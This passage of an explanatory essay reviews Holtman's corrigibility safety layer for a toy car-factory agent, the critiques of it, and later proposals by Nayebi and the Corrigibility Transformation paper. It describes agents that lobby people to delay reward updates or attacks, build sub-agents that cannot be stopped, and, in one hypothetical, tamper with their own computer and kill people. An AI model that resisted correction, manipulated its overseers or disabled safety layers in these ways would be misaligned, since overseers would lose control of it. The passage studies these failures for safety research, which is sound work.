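V(R_S) is the reward an agent pursuing R_S could earn from the current state onward. The threshold of 5 is half the reward from one normal step of electric-car production, so the penalty protects only a minimal ability to obey R_S. With the penalty, the agent gives up the car in step 3 and keeps the line working.

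The penalty also enters the V(R_N) part of the balancing term, so it counts equally before and after the button press and gives the agent no reason to change when the press happens. One forum user thought that g_c was meant to preserve the shutdown mechanism and would make the agent want to press the button. Holtman replied that g_c preserves the equipment needed after the press, not the button itself. He argued that if g_c rewarded a press, the agent would have lobbied in the simulation and the proof would have failed.

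The penalty also affects which sub-agents the agent builds. Holtman gave the agent the option of building a second petrol line run by a sub-agent that either obeys or ignores a stop signal. Both versions cost the same. The corrected agent has no preference between them without g_c, but with g_c it builds the one that can be stopped. After a press, an unstoppable line would lose 20 a step under R_S while the main line could earn only 10, so V(R_S) would fall below the threshold.

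The agent still sends the stop signal only after the press. The signal takes a step to arrive, so the second line makes ten more petrol cars in the meantime. The uncorrected agent sends the signal one step earlier because it takes the coming press into account.

Holtman also tried reducing the balancing term to 90 percent of its value instead of adding g_c. The agent then takes some account of what happens after the button press, and it builds the line that can stop. But the press also leaves it slightly worse off, and it lobbies twice to delay it.

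None of these versions gives the agent a reason to make every sub-agent stoppable. Suppose a sub-agent makes only petrol engines. R_S counts finished cars, so engines never reduce V(R_S), and g_c has no effect even if the sub-agent goes on making them forever. Designers could penalize unstoppable sub-agents directly, but they would first have to define "sub-agent" and "stopped" without leaving loopholes. Holtman gives the example of a hobby club whose members build petrol engines for fun with a subsidy from the agent. After the button is pressed, the agent would probably end the subsidy, but it isn't clear whether it should also disband the club, or stop the members from starting another with their own money.

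He also suggests that society could make components for stoppable sub-agents cheaper than the alternatives. But for the fourth desideratum, he relies mainly on an incentive he expects advanced agents to have anyway. If an agent is unsure which sub-goals it will pursue in the future, it benefits from sub-agents it can stop and redirect. The factory simulations cannot test this expectation, because their agent predicts its future perfectly.

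## Lobbying that the proof permits, and the dispute over what the model shows

In the revised version of his 2019 paper, Holtman adds that an agent can provably satisfy all six desiderata and still do some "lobbying for other reasons". *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman 2020) gives an example. It turns the stop button into a terminal for repeated updates, then constructs a factory in which the corrected agent lobbies.

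### From a button to a terminal

The button allows only one change, a switch to the reward function R_S, which the designers had to write before they started the agent. Holtman came to think that an agent would be much more useful if it could accept updates while running, partly because safe shutdown behavior is hard to specify in advance. With the terminal, authorized people can upload a new reward function at any time to close a loophole, set a different goal or make the agent switch itself off.

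Without a balancing term, the terminal would give the agent a strong incentive to manipulate people. It could gain enormously by persuading them to upload a function that returns a huge reward at every step. Holtman therefore applies the balancing term at every update:

V(previous reward function) − V(new reward function)

In the original factory, the agent with this design never lobbies either. It also wouldn't resist if people later told it to make petrol cars again, even if that made global warming worse. Holtman says the design makes the agent safer but doesn't make the whole toy world safer.

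Holtman proves two properties. First, as with the button, the agent acts until the next update as if it would keep its current reward function forever. Second, the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the future signals from the terminal, provided that a change in the signals affects the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. "Signals" means the digital copies inside the agent's computer, so the agent may still care about the terminal as a physical object, for instance as a source of spare parts.

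### An attack that never happens

In the second toy world, people can also stop petrol cars by attacking the factory. If they upload the new function and the agent keeps making petrol cars, they try the terminal again, find that it has no effect and conclude that something is broken. After three steps of unwanted petrol cars, they attack and permanently disable the petrol line, leaving the electric line intact. The agent can lobby to delay both the attack and the update.

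The corrected agent never provokes this attack, because it switches to electric cars as soon as people update it. But its balancing term includes the value of an imagined future in which an agent pursuing R_N ignores the update and the people attack.

Suppose first that lobbying could delay the update but could not delay the attack directly. With 19 steps left and no attack, the imagined future was worth 173. With an attack after three steps, it is worth only about 114, because the agent earns 20 a step for three steps and 10 a step after that. Delaying the update from the end of step 6 to the end of step 7 also delays the imagined attack by a step. That adds 10 in step 10, which is worth about 6.6 in step 6. The agent gives up only 2 by lobbying, so it has a reason to lobby.

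In Holtman's simulation, lobbying can delay the attack directly too, and the corrected agent lobbies only at intermediate powers:

| Lobbying power | What the corrected agent does before the update |
|---|---|
| 0, 0.2, 0.3 | Doesn't lobby |
| 0.4 | Lobbies from step 5 |
| 0.5 | Lobbies from step 4 |
| 0.6 | Lobbies from step 3 |
| 0.7 | Lobbies from step 4 |
| 0.8 | Lobbies from step 6 |
| 1.0, 2.0, 5.0 | Doesn't lobby |

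At 0.4, the run begins `pppp>>>>#`, so the agent delays the update from the end of step 6 to the end of step 8.

The traces are consistent with each lobbying action delaying the attack by the same amount, whether the agent takes it before or after the update. Discounting favors lobbying late, so the agent leaves it for the imagined future if there is enough time. At a power of 1.0, 16 lobbying actions are enough to put off the attack until the factory closes, and all of them fit into the steps after the update. At 0.8, the agent needs 19, one more than will fit, so it starts in step 6. That delays the update, so more of the planned lobbying takes place in the real factory. At 0.3 and below, the extra delay doesn't make up for the cars the agent would forgo by lobbying.

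Holtman finds it encouraging that the incentive disappears as the agent becomes more powerful, but that result depends on the attack being as easy to delay as the update. In the calculation above, where lobbying couldn't delay the attack directly, an agent with a power of 1.0 would give up 2 to gain 6.6. People who believe that a machine is out of control may well be harder to persuade than people who are still debating a new law.

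None of this contradicts the proof, since an agent that kept R_N forever would lose income in the attack and would lobby too. The balancing term compensates for the change of reward function, but not for anything else people might do because of the update.

Holtman was looking for better balancing terms, but he doubted that any could remove the remaining incentive in every real case. He accepted the limitation because he saw no way to measure manipulation without leaving loopholes. Designers could penalize a robot for restraining someone on the way to the terminal, which a camera system might detect, but they couldn't build a sensor for manipulation in general. The balancing term needs only signals that are easy to provide.

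### Bureaucratic blindness

Holtman calls the agent's disregard of coming updates "bureaucratic blindness". Because of it, the corrected agent expanded its petrol line in the last step before the button press. In a similar test in the 2020 paper, an uncorrected agent with a lobbying power of 0.2 invested in step 5 but not in step 6, because by step 6 it could no longer recover the cost before the update.

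Holtman compares the corrected agent to a government agency that keeps granting solar panel subsidies until a new policy takes effect, although its staff know that the subsidies have failed. Similarly, a project team may declare the risk of cancellation out of scope and set aside no resources for lobbying upper management to keep the project alive, which leaves management in control. This comparison does not cover the second toy world. An office that ignores a coming policy change might still try to delay it if the announcement would probably set off a strike.

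The blindness also made the agent neglect its electric-car line until Holtman added a penalty. When people can change the reward function through a terminal, designers don't know what they will ask for next, so he extends the penalty to a set of possible reward functions. The penalty could, for example, discourage the agent from specializing the factory so much that nobody could convert it to make paperclips.

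Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed making agents defer to people by leaving the agents uncertain about their objective. Holtman's agent, by contrast, is fully certain of its objective at every step. Holtman thinks designers might combine the two methods, since each could leave different gaps.

### Whether the proof applies to real agents

In an online discussion in 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility* with Soares, warned readers that he would be very surprised if the 2019 paper fulfilled the claims in its abstract. He had not yet looked at the paper and didn't identify an error. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who had read about six pages, agreed and gave reasons.

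The abstract describes a safety layer that "adds corrigibility to arbitrarily advanced utility maximizing agents". Turner read this as a claim about how such agents would behave in the real world. He thought Holtman had proved something much narrower, that the agent is indifferent to the event "button pressed" if the environment is known and designers can identify that event in the agent's model of the environment. Calling such an agent corrigible suggests that it has the broader property people usually mean by the word.

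Holtman replied that Turner's description was broadly correct. The paper defines corrigibility by its list of desiderata, and the abstract limits the result to "non-hostile universes". Holtman offered a method that leaves a low but non-zero risk, and said that nobody could provide a guarantee for all circumstances. His reply addresses the expectation of a guarantee, but not Turner's complaint about the word "corrigibility". The second toy world supports Turner, because its agent meets every formal desideratum and still lobbies the people who are supposed to correct it. Holtman has since tried to avoid the term in his technical papers.

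Turner also asked how an agent could tell worlds in which people press the button from worlds in which a rock falls on it. Holtman answered that it doesn't have to, because any press should stop the agent, whatever the cause. He doesn't trust a learned system to distinguish people from rocks in every emergency, and would rather accept an occasional accidental stop. This meets the objection as far as stopping is concerned, because the agent only has to respond to a signal that arrives in its own computer.

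The objection about a known environment is harder to answer. Holtman's 2020 paper includes a design for an agent that learns how its world works. The design splits the learned model into one part that predicts the terminal's signal and another that predicts everything else without using the signal. This makes the agent indifferent to the signal from the start, however little it has learned, because indifference depends on how the agent calculates, not on whether its predictions are right.

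Wrong predictions can still lead the agent to destroy the safety layer. In Holtman's example, the agent could raise its recorded car count by driving a robot into the building that houses its computer and tampering with the data. Sensors would detect the robot and trigger a penalty. But this robot has pink polka dots, which the agent has never seen on a robot in that building, and the agent wrongly predicts only a 0.027 percent chance per step of triggering the penalty. It sends the robot in, corrupts its software and causes an explosion that kills several people. Holtman considers this sequence unlikely. He argues that proof alone is not enough to reduce such risks, but that engineers can reduce them through testing, physical barriers and safety margins, as they do with bridges.

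Turner doubted that testing would be enough, because people might not survive a test of a very advanced agent, and nobody can keep the world from changing afterwards. Holtman suggested keeping the agent in a factory and controlling what enters it. That could work for a car factory, but much less well for the agents with internet access that motivated his 2019 paper.

### Whether training would produce such an agent

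The factory agent maximizes its reward function because Holtman programmed it to, but developers who train a neural network have less control. A commenter under *New paper* called it an "extraordinarily strong assumption" that developers can choose an agent's utility function. The commenter had co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on trained systems that develop objectives of their own. If developers trained a model on a reward with a balancing term, the model might not learn to behave as that reward specifies.

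Holtman agreed that training might not preserve the indifference exactly. He would prefer to train the agent first and add the balancing term afterwards, which is possible in principle because the term works even when nobody understands the reward function. The critic objected that the trained model might be too opaque for anyone to add the term, that the agent could act dangerously during training, and that it might later find a way to disable the term.

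Holtman answered two of these. He meant the training to take place in a virtual environment, and agreed that training in a real one would need further safeguards. He also argued that the agent might know how to disable the layer but would have no incentive to, because the new reward function also gives it a reason to preserve the layer. That reply assumes that the developers have already installed the function successfully. On opacity, he acknowledged that he didn't know whether or how anyone could add the term to a neural network. It would be easier with an agent that explicitly searches through possible actions and scores each one numerically, as the factory agent does. The objection therefore still applies to neural networks without such a search.

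The critic also expected that an agent indifferent to the button would find other ways to influence people. He preferred agents that care only about reward in the current episode. Holtman worried that such an agent might ignore the long-term effects of its actions, and that nobody could ensure that any successors it built would have the same limitation.

### Later proposals

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes an agent that looks only one step ahead but still takes account of long-term effects. Each action comes in two versions, one that accepts updates and one that refuses them at no cost. The agent's reward for either version is

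Q(action, refusing updates) + δ if it accepts updates

Q is the long-run value, under the original goal, of taking the action while refusing updates, and δ is a small bonus. Q is the same whether the agent accepts or refuses updates, so the bonus makes it accept. Using resources to prevent an update would only lower its score, because it could already refuse without using any.

Much like Holtman's balancing term, this removes the incentive to manipulate by valuing actions as if no update would take effect, so it may share the weakness he found in his second toy world. If people would attack a factory that refused their update, and the forecast used for Q included such attacks, an action that delayed their decision could have a higher value.

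*Corrigibility Transformation* tested agents in simple navigation puzzles and language models writing code, and found that both accepted shutdown and changes of goal. The language models received the transformed goal in their prompts, so the result shows that a model can follow such a goal when told to. It does not settle the critic's concern, which was whether training on the goal would produce a model that holds it.

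Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a workshop paper published in February 2026, ranks the agent's objectives instead of balancing them. In order of priority, the agent must:

1. wait for a person's approval before acting,
2. keep the off switch working,
3. say only true things,
4. avoid irreversible effects,
5. do its task.

Nayebi sets the weights so that no gain on the task can make up for breaking a higher rule. The factory agent would have to ask permission before each step and couldn't lobby with false claims, though it could still propose a campaign of true but one-sided arguments. The fourth rule is supposed to block misleading truths that lead to irreversible outcomes, but one of its suggested measures is whether someone could press the switch within the next step. Lobbying changes only whether people want to press the switch, not whether they can, so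 that measure probably wouldn't detect it. Much would depend on whether people recognized the proposal as lobbying and refused. Constant requests for approval also raise Carey's worry again that there would be little point in giving the agent autonomy.

Nayebi cites Armstrong's original indifference proposal but not Holtman's work, which seems to conflict with one of Nayebi's theorems. Under that theorem, no agent maximizing a single reward can meet all five original desiderata in every world where it can gain by replacing all its future rewards with a larger constant. Holtman's agent would judge the replacement by its current reward function and would normally refuse it, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to his design.

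The ranked design also partly addresses the problem of imperfect training. Nayebi proves that if the learned objectives are close to the intended ones and the agent plans nearly optimally, the probability of a violation in a single step is at most proportional to the combined error. But the bound requires a limit on the error in every possible situation, including those that never came up in training. Nayebi presents the design as a guide to what developers should try to learn and measure, not as a ready-made solution for current language models.
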